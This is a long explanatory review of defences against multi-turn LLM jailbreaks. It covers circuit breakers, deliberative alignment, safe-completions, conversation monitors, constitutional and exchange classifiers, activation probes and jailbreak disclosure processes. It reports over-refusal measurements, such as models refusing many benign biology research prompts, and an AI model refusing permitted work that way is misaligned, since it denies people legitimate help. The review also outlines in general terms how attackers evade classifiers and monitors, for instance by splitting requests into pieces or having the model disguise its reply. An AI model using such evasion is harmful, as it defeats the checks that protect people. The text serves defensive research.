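Training on conversations still teaches the model which requests to refuse. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead tried to disrupt harmful answers, regardless of the request that led to them. They reasoned that attackers can word a request in countless ways, but the model has to pass through similar internal states to write the harmful answer.

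The method needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful replies, and the retain set contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3, correct refusals. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy through a small number of added weights. For a harmful text x_s, the training minimises

L_s = max(0, cos(rep_orig(x_s), rep_cb(x_s)))

Here rep_orig(x_s) and rep_cb(x_s) are the original and new models' activations on the text, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising L_s therefore turns the model's activations away from the direction they used to take when it wrote harmful text. Because the loss takes the maximum of the cosine and zero, training stops turning them once the two sets are at right angles.

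For a harmless text x_r, the training minimises the distance between the old and new activations:

L_r = ‖rep_orig(x_r) − rep_cb(x_r)‖

The full objective is c_s L_s + c_r L_r, where L_s is the loss that redirects harmful states and L_r is the loss that restores ordinary behaviour. Training starts with all the weight on L_s and gradually shifts until the two losses count equally, so the model first learns to break off harmful text and then recovers its ordinary behaviour. When the training works, an attempt at a harmful answer often turns into gibberish.

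| | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

These are large gains, and the model needs no extra computation when people use it. An older method, which trained Mistral-7B against one automated attack, lowered the average only to 31.7% and cut the conversation score to 6.00. The main drawback of circuit breakers was over-refusal, which almost tripled on Llama-3. Zou and colleagues measured it on real user requests from WildChat, a public collection. The usual test, XSTest, would have been misleading because its questions were in the retain set.

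"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" presented its result as applying to single-turn conversations. Scale AI's testers and later automated attacks showed that it carried over poorly to longer ones. The training data may be part of the reason. To get past Llama-3's refusals, the researchers removed the user's requests from the circuit breaker training set and kept only the harmful replies, so the model learned to recognise harmful text with almost no conversation before it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when the preceding conversation is longer, the model's internal representation of the same harmful text looks more benign.

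### Reasoning over a written policy

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, so it can consider where a conversation has been heading. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used this reasoning for safety in its o-series models. In earlier methods, people or models used the written safety policy to label examples, but the trained model never received the policy and had to infer the rules from the labels.

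OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then adds the relevant part of its safety policy to the system prompt and has a model generate a chain of thought and an answer to each safety-related prompt. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so the model must learn to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that get high scores from a reward model that also has the policy. Because no person has to write or label the answers, new examples are cheaper to produce when the policy changes.

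OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) compares the model with GPT-4o. On a difficult set of requests for disallowed content, o1 replied safely to 92%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, o1 answered 94%, slightly more than GPT-4o's 92.4%. On these tests, o1 was safer without refusing more harmless requests. Requests that combined text and images showed more of a trade-off. o1 answered 96% of the harmless ones, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, but replied safely to 96% of the harmful ones, compared with 99% for GPT-4o.

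The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 was also more capable than the model it was compared with. It also provides limited evidence about jailbreak chains. The closest test used toxic conversations from real users, where safe replies rose from 94.5% to 98%, but those users were not necessarily trying to lead the model towards an unsafe reply over several turns. The reasoning also adds time and computation to each reply. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces some of the unsafe behaviour that remains after this training to the base model.

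*ShallowDefend* (2026) applies a similar idea turn by turn. The model assesses the user's underlying intent, commits to complying or refusing, and only then writes its reply. This method uses the tendency of a model's opening words to determine the rest of its output, which Qi and colleagues had found to be a weakness. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the model's decision matches the conversation's label as harmful or harmless, so training doesn't need a second model to judge the reply. But if every turn of an attack is labeled harmful, this version could teach the model to refuse innocent openings, as in the experiment by Shen, Wei and colleagues.

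### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's o3 learned to refuse requests based on the user's apparent intent. It fully answered one technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a blunter request for the same information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how safe-completions, which OpenAI adopted with GPT-5, correct this.

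The method keeps the first stages of deliberative alignment but gives the model three options: a direct answer, a safe general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour, which now asks whether the reply would make harm materially easier, not whether the request resembles a request for criminal advice. If the user states a harmful aim, the model should still refuse. In reinforcement learning, each reply i earns

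r_i = h_i × s_i

where h_i is its helpfulness and s_i its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, a general answer scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Their rewards are 0.18, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer. Adding the two scores would have put the detailed answer level with the bare refusal, at 1.1 each. Multiplying them ensures that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero.

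OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. It compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The new method made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones, apart from a small loss on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Human reviewers, who did not have OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%.

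The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. An attack success rate would not show this improvement, because it counts vague and detailed unsafe replies equally. Part of the difference may come from other changes between the two models, though the controlled comparison showed the same trend.

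The reward covers one reply at a time, so it doesn't directly penalize several safe replies that add up to something dangerous.

### Reading the conversation as it develops

Some defences from 2026 look for this accumulation and leave the main model unchanged. *THRD* surrounds the model with three checks, each carried out by prompting a language model. They rate the newest message, look for escalation in the history, and judge whether the last reply may have helped an attacker. THRD combines them into a risk score for turn i:

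F_i = R_i + (1 − (R_i − 1)/4) × √(α J_h² + β J_r²)

R_i is the rating of the newest message, from 1 to 5. J_h is positive if the history looked malicious at the previous turn and zero otherwise. J_r is defined the same way for the last reply, and α and β are fixed weights. The factor in brackets is 1 when the newest message looks harmless and 0 when it looks as dangerous as possible. The history therefore counts most when the newest message looks harmless, as messages in a chain typically do. THRD adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three consecutive turns. It answers normally up to a score of 2, answers under restrictions up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

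THRD cut the success rate of two automated multi-turn attacks on two small open models from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. Models using it refused 2.8 percentage points more of the harmless XSTest questions than undefended models did, whereas a rival defence that checked each turn separately made Llama-3-8B refuse 99.6% of those questions. THRD's larger drawback is a delay of 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card, mostly from analysing the conversation history. That delay would be hard to accept in an ordinary chat service.

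Once THRD refuses a message, it also refuses every later message in that conversation. Without this rule, one attack's success rate rose from 1.6% to 5.2%. Scale AI similarly found in 2024 that its testers broke Cygnet on 17 more goals when they could continue a conversation after the safeguard had interrupted it. But the rule also means that a single mistaken refusal ends a harmless conversation. If each harmless turn has an independent 1% chance of a mistaken refusal, about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations will end early. XSTest cannot measure this effect because it uses single prompts.

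*One Turn Too Late* sets its monitor, TurnGate, a more exact task: to stop the conversation at the first reply that would give the user enough information to cause harm. The researchers define this as the closure turn

t* = min { t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1 }

where x_t is the conversation so far, including the reply the model has written but not yet sent, and Suff equals 1 if that text is sufficient for the harmful goal g. In a harmless conversation, t* is infinite. The monitor has to read the unsent reply because the model's own information may complete the set.

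To train TurnGate, the researchers built 16,000 conversations on chemistry and computer security. They marked the closure turn in each harmful conversation and paired the conversation with a harmless one on the same topic with similar vocabulary. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the monitor for letting earlier replies through and blocking at the closure turn. The monitor was penalized for missing the closure turn, blocking a harmless conversation, or stopping a harmful one too soon, with a larger penalty the earlier it stopped.

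TurnGate missed 17.7% of harmful conversations when tested on new conversations. It stopped 41.4% at the right turn and 40.9% too early. Llama Guard missed 99.8%, and GPT-5.2, prompted to monitor the conversation in sequence, missed 41.2%. TurnGate's early stops prevent the harm, but they happen while the conversation is still acceptable, so they could also block an honest user who asked the same things.

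TurnGate also blocked 16.6% of the harmless conversations. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose harmless conversations that resembled attacks. But chemists and security staff have conversations like these every day, so the figure may be realistic for them.

*Conf-Guard* (2026) tries to guarantee, with at least a chosen probability, that the system halts a conversation no later than the last acceptable turn. Such guarantees normally assume that new conversations resemble the ones used to set the halting threshold, but an attacker who learns how the system behaves has strong reason to write conversations that differ from them.

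### How often harmless requests fail

The small increases in over-refusal reported for several of these repairs were measured largely on XSTest, which has become too easy for the newest models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5. The share of XSTest questions they consistently refused ranged from 0.4% to 2.8% across models. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, it ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%. A repair that barely changes a model's XSTest score may therefore still block many legitimate requests.

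Needless refusals can be an even bigger problem for specialists. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested a range of leading models on biological research prompts. The models refused in 20.0% of 4,226 trials with benign prompts, and in many others they answered only in part or refused indirectly. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. If its refusals tracked risk, it would have refused the borderline prompts more often.

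Retraining a model can correct only the model's own refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, another difficult set of harmless prompts, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused about three quarters of the apparent over-refusal.

These benchmarks also provide little evidence about long conversations, where a harmless user may encounter a safeguard many times. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless conversations, like those built for TurnGate, are a better test of conversation-level repairs.

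### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, including circuit breakers, against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

The gains above are therefore best understood as protection against the attacks tested, not against a determined person who studies the defence. THRD's near-zero rates deserve particular caution, since its developers acknowledge that attacks optimised against its prompts or scoring could make it less effective. The evidence for TurnGate is somewhat better. In a further test, the attacker could try another route after a blocked turn, and the monitor still cut the attacker's success rate by up to 45% in one category of harm, though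 the attacker was limited to five iterations.

Measurements of over-refusal are more dependable than measurements of attack success, because attackers change their prompts to get around a safeguard and harmless users don't. The repairs can still stop copied jailbreaks and casual attempts, and account-level safeguards are more likely to detect an attacker who needs many tries. But before accepting more over-refusal in return for a lower attack success rate, a developer should check that the lower rate holds up against testers who adapt their prompts.

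Developers now test multi-turn conversations separately from single requests. An Anthropic system card, for example, reports multi-turn results apart from its single-turn tests of harmful and benign requests. Outside tests suggest that this separation is necessary. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* measured success rates of 2.19% for single-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 and 11.16% for multi-turn attacks. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, and its results are not comparable with Scale AI's 70% from 2024. Within Cisco's tests, however, multi-turn attacks succeeded about five times as often as single-turn attacks on Claude and about nine times as often on GPT-5.4.

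## Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Classifiers around a model can block a harmful answer even when the model's safety training fails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its two filters checked the user's input and the model's output separately. A year later, Anthropic's researchers published a successor that reads both together, because testers had obtained harmful replies that looked harmless without the user's input.

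### Filters trained from written rules

The constitution in the name is a list of rules in ordinary language, separate from the document that sets out Claude's values. It describes both forbidden and permitted content. In the chemical weapons version, purifying a restricted chemical is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted. The researchers considered the list of permitted content essential for limiting over-refusal, since the classifiers learn the boundary from examples of both kinds.

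The researchers use the rules to generate synthetic training data. A model without safety training writes questions in every category, then harmful and harmless replies. Further steps translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker adds new attempts, some spread over several turns. The researchers also included harmless text from contractors. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate a new training set without first collecting real attacks.

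Anthropic fine-tuned two language models on this data. The input classifier checked what the user had sent, and its training also covered attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier estimated, after each token the model generated, how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and the system cut the reply off once the estimate crossed a threshold. Some harmful text can get through before the cutoff, which happened in 117 of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks in a test.

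### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic had outsiders attack a prototype before it made the system practical. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 of those invited took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about these weapons. For each question, a language model listed the key points in answers from a model without safeguards. A reply counted as a success if it included at least half as many of these points as those answers did.

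The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had answers to more than five. They found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, for instance with long replies that collected points but were of little practical use. One report seemed to be a complete success, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

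The main weakness of this result is that the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. No ordinary product could refuse that much, and a filter this strict is naturally hard to get past.

The researchers then used smaller models to build a more lenient version that needed less compute and covered only chemical weapons. These classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased compute by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic reported that this increase was not statistically significant.

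The bounty testers attacked the strict prototype, but the 0.38% figure comes from a later filter that covered a narrower subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times as high.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration in which people attacked a version of the classifiers focused on chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline. The participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader told them immediately whether a reply was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas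 it could have patched a live product.

Incomplete protection may still be worth having if an attacker needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every step has to succeed. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with half the detail. Based on their most successful tester, they give the attacker a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half, so the chance of completing a step is

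0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a 50-step process, the chance of overall success is 0.95^50, or about 8%, without the classifiers and 0.77^50, or about two in a million, with them. These figures assume that each step gets one independent try. The researchers acknowledge that a real user could often recover from a bad answer by asking a follow-up question, which would make the difference much smaller.

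### Why separate filters missed some harm

A user's message may define what the words in the reply will mean, so that a filter reading only the reply finds nothing wrong with it. Similarly, neither the question sheet of a multiple-choice exam nor a list of letters gives away the answers, but together they make an answer key.

Separate input and output filters, however accurate, sometimes cannot block a harmful exchange without also blocking a harmless one. Suppose input x₁ followed by reply y₁ is harmful, but x₁ followed by y₂ and x₂ followed by y₁ are both harmless. Separate filters can stop the harmful pair only by blocking x₁ whatever the reply, or y₁ whatever the input, and either choice also blocks a harmless pair. A classifier that reads the input and reply together can block only the harmful pair.

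Cunningham and colleagues found two broad groups of attacks on the 2025 design. One split the request into harmless-looking pieces spread through the input, and the other got the model to disguise its reply. These methods often reduced the quality of the model's answers.

### The exchange classifier and the cascade

An exchange classifier judges the user's input first, as the old input filter did, and then judges the reply alongside that input as the model generates the reply. This also helps against scattered requests, because the pieces often come back together in the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifiers could judge whole exchanges without special training. However, the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now had to read the output too.

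The table compares the systems, and its first row is Anthropic's rebuild of the 2025 design. A serious vulnerability here is one that lets an attacker get at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Refusals in real traffic |
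|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate of vulnerabilities was less than half that of the separate filters, but with so few cases this could easily be luck. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about one time in twenty. The comparison is not well controlled, because the systems guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed some questions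 and prizes between campaigns.

Testers also needed longer to break the exchange classifier completely. Four of the 13 methods that worked on the separate filters got answers to all the questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours by the testers' own count. Only one method did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

A large classifier on every exchange is expensive, and nearly all traffic is harmless. The cascade therefore uses a small classifier to screen everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier never refuses anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without users noticing. The average cost per exchange is

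C = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the small and large classifiers and f is the share of traffic that goes on to the large one. In Anthropic's cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and f was about 10%, so C was about 43% of the cost of using the large classifier throughout. Together with newer, more efficient models and other engineering changes, this made the cascade 5.4 times cheaper than the original exchange classifier.

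The drawback is that the large classifier never gets to judge an exchange that the small one lets through. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had warned of this in earlier work at Anthropic. If the small classifier misses a share m₁ of attacks and the large one misses a share m₂ of the rest, the cascade as a whole misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

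This is never less than m₁, however good the large classifier is. On a fixed set of test prompts, a cascade can still slightly outperform the large classifier alone, because the small classifier screens out some of the large one's false alarms. But an attacker can look for prompts that reliably fool the small classifier. Anthropic tried to reduce this risk by setting the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the great majority of Anthropic's past red-teaming examples.

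No single method found in the bounty programme got the cascade to answer all eight questions at the level of an unguarded model. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. This qualifies the abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version, which presents the cascade as the production-grade system and cites the bounty result as evidence that it protects against universal jailbreaks. The bounty result shows how hard the cascade was to break for the people the bounty attracted, but it is a poor guide to what a well-equipped specialist could do.

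### Probes on the model's activations

Even a small classifier has to process all the text again. A linear probe avoids this by using the activations that the guarded model has already computed. At token t it calculates

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at that token from every layer of the model. The weights W determine how strongly each activation counts as evidence of harm, and b is a constant. σ converts the total into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

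A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless reply. The researchers therefore trained the probe on a sliding-window average of its raw scores, the values before σ is applied:

z̄_t = (1/M) × Σ (Wᵀψ_{t−k} + b), for k = 0 to M − 1

With M = 16, the average covers the current token and the 15 before it, so a high value requires fairly consistent evidence of harm. Much longer windows made the probe worse. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it then has to store only one number between tokens.

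The training labels caused another problem. Each label covered a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can open in exactly the same way as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of about one half throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token's error the weight

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

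where the sum runs over all the tokens s in the exchange and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose an exchange has three averaged scores, −2, 0 and 4, and τ is 1. The weights are then about 0.2%, 1.8% and 98%. If the exchange is harmful, the probe loses almost nothing for scoring its opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all the weight falls on the mistaken high score. That is the error that matters most in practice, because one alarm is enough to stop a reply.

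On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so a combination of them did better than either alone. In the final system the probe monitors everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier. The system then decides on a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

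z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and sent about 198,000 queries. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

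These are the best results of the four systems, but the low rate is based on a single vulnerability, and the testers sent only about a third as many queries as they sent to the cascade. The experts who broke the cascade worked outside the bounty, so a clean bounty result does not show that such people would fail against its successor. The UK AI Security Institute has since found automated attacks on classifiers of this kind. Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output, but *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* noted that probes might be weaker under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model under attack.

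### The cost to users

At a refusal rate of 0.38%, the classifiers would block 38,000 of 10 million harmless exchanges, compared with 5,000 at a rate of 0.05%. The lower rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, during which the classifiers ran in the background. Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop.

That comparison overstates the improvement, because the two rates measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals in a small sample, with a filter that covered only chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design and measured it on real traffic, it refused 0.073%, or 7,300 in 10 million. On that basis, the final system reduced refusals by about a third. But it refused more than the cascade without a probe, which would have refused 3,600 in 10 million. Anthropic accepted those extra refusals in exchange for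 a system that cost an eighth as much and had a lower rate of vulnerabilities.

Because real attacks are rare, most blocked exchanges may be harmless even when the false-positive rate is low. Suppose a classifier screens 10 million harmless exchanges and 1,000 harmful ones. If it wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless exchanges and catches 95% of the harmful ones, it makes 5,000 mistaken blocks and 950 correct ones, so about five in six blocked exchanges are harmless. A single block is therefore weak evidence against a user, although repeated blocks on one account are stronger evidence.

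The mistakes also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions than in general traffic, so a chemist may run into the filter regularly while most people never notice it. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of the conversation. Over 20 exchanges, the 0.05% rate becomes about a 1% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

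### What Google and OpenAI disclose

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed error rates for probes that detect cyber misuse. The researchers developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the ones Google now uses in its public Gemini products. The study covers only the model's input, so it does not address harm that depends on the reply.

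Like Anthropic's researchers before them, Google's researchers found that a probe that averages its evidence over the whole input works badly on long inputs, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. The Google researchers instead took a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and used the highest result. They compared this method with the simple average and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

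| Error | Simple averaging probe | Selected window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in very long inputs | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The window nearly solved the problem of length, but the selected probe still missed about a quarter of the conversations that escalated towards an attack. This is partly because Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as serious as a missed attack when they set the threshold. The rates come from research tests, and Google could choose a different threshold for its products.

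Google also recommends a cascade, in which its probe decides the clear cases, harmful or harmless, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on everything, though the margins of error were wide. The selected probe missed 42% of the prompts that another model had rewritten to conceal an attack, and the researchers write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

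The first stage of OpenAI's filter checks for sensitive topics such as biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for harmful content or a jailbreak attempt. A topic filter may be harder to fool with a polite or indirect request, since the attacker has to hide the subject as well as the intent. But it also sends a large share of legitimate biology questions to the slower model, which has to distinguish them from the harmful ones.

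OpenAI also monitors activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) summarises a November 2026 post by OpenAI researchers, which describes a probe that weights the evidence from earlier tokens and learns from one label per turn. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports safer behaviour where the risk emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request. That result concerns the model's own replies, not how often the classifiers would catch such a conversation.

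The three companies' figures are not comparable enough to rank. Anthropic counts the methods that human testers found against a complete system, while Google reports error rates on fixed sets of prompts. The figures also cover different domains, and harmful requests in computer security are especially hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

### Long sessions with agents

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a newer probe for agents, whose sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It carries a compact memory from token to token, so earlier messages can affect the current score. They divided each session into short chunks, such as one request or one action, and had a language model label each chunk. This largely avoids the problem of labels that cover a whole exchange. In a direct comparison, chunk labels made the probe much better at locating harm, while whole-session labels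 were slightly better for deciding whether a session contained any harm.

The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in new sessions, with a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. At a stricter limit of 1%, the probe's rate fell to 65.0%, so its advantage depends on how many false alarms a service will tolerate. The harmless sessions in this test resembled attacks. On 3,217 real coding sessions, some more than a million tokens long, the probe flagged only 0.56% at the 5% setting. The language models flagged fewer, at most 0.09%, but they judged whole sessions, so they could not have intervened partway.

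The probe can also raise an alarm too late or not at all. In 795 of 2,828 harmful sessions, it raised its first alarm after the first harmful chunk, and in 168 it raised none. The researchers also replayed successful attacks that a commercial red-teaming system had recorded against the company's model. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply. At least one recorded attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attacking system had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who did could probably find more attacks that get through.

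### Narrow domains, separate sessions and open weights

Each of these classifiers protects only the domain it was trained for. Anthropic's constitution lets it write rules for another subject fairly quickly, as it has done for computer security, including for the classifier it added for Fable 5. But every new domain needs its own training data and tests and adds its own false alarms. Alfano and colleagues also expect that extending their probe to biological weapons would require new data, policies and evaluations.

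An exchange classifier also judges each session separately. It can connect a reply to something the user wrote earlier in the conversation, but it cannot detect a task split across sessions or accounts. Detecting such a task requires the linked monitoring described earlier.

Faults in the surrounding software can also make a good classifier ineffective. Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in their infrastructure had created effective jailbreaks, and they treat reliable software as a security requirement.

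These classifiers don't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone with a copy can run it without them. Probes that need little compute make it easier for a company that hosts an open model to add monitoring, though whoever operates the server still decides whether to turn it on. Alfano and colleagues built their probe to work with SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving language models, and found that it reduced output speed by only 0.6% when it had its own graphics card.

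## How a reported jailbreak is patched

People still find ways past the filters around leading models, so developers need to hear about new jailbreaks and respond to them. They have borrowed most of their process from software security, although it fits jailbreaks imperfectly. In software security, a researcher reports a flaw and the company confirms, rates and fixes it.

To patch a jailbreak, the developer retrains the model or a classifier on examples. This makes a harmful reply less likely but rarely impossible, and may also change how the system treats harmless requests. For example, Anthropic reported that the classifier it trained after a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Software patches are more reliable because an engineer can correct the faulty code, which a jailbroken model doesn't have. The same attack then fails every time, and anyone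 can check whether a computer runs the corrected version. Developers do have one advantage over software companies, because a hosted model runs on their own servers and a patch reaches every user at once without installation.

### Receiving and reproducing a report

Researchers report jailbreaks through different channels depending on the developer and the subject. Anthropic has an open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and a paid programme, which researchers apply to join, for biological ones. Anyone can also report universal jailbreaks related to biological threats through a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. In June 2026 the company said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI accepts reports of biological jailbreaks through a private programme.

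Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on the feedback options in its products, which have no place to describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

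The developer's staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak. One failed attempt is weak evidence that it doesn't work, because the model chooses its replies partly at random. If a jailbreak works one time in five, ten tries will all fail about 11% of the time. A chain is harder to reproduce than a single prompt, because its later messages respond to replies that will probably differ on a second run. Staff therefore need the whole session, not just the last message. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute recommend making reports easy to track and reproduce by using unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

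OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts reports of third-party prompt injection, a problem related to jailbreaks, only if the attack works at least half the time. A threshold like this saves staff time but would work poorly for jailbreaks, because an attacker who can keep trying can succeed with a less reliable method.

### Grading its severity

The most detailed published system is the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from Anthropic, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

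- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many distinct targets and tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no near-term fix, or if it becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unpatched findings.

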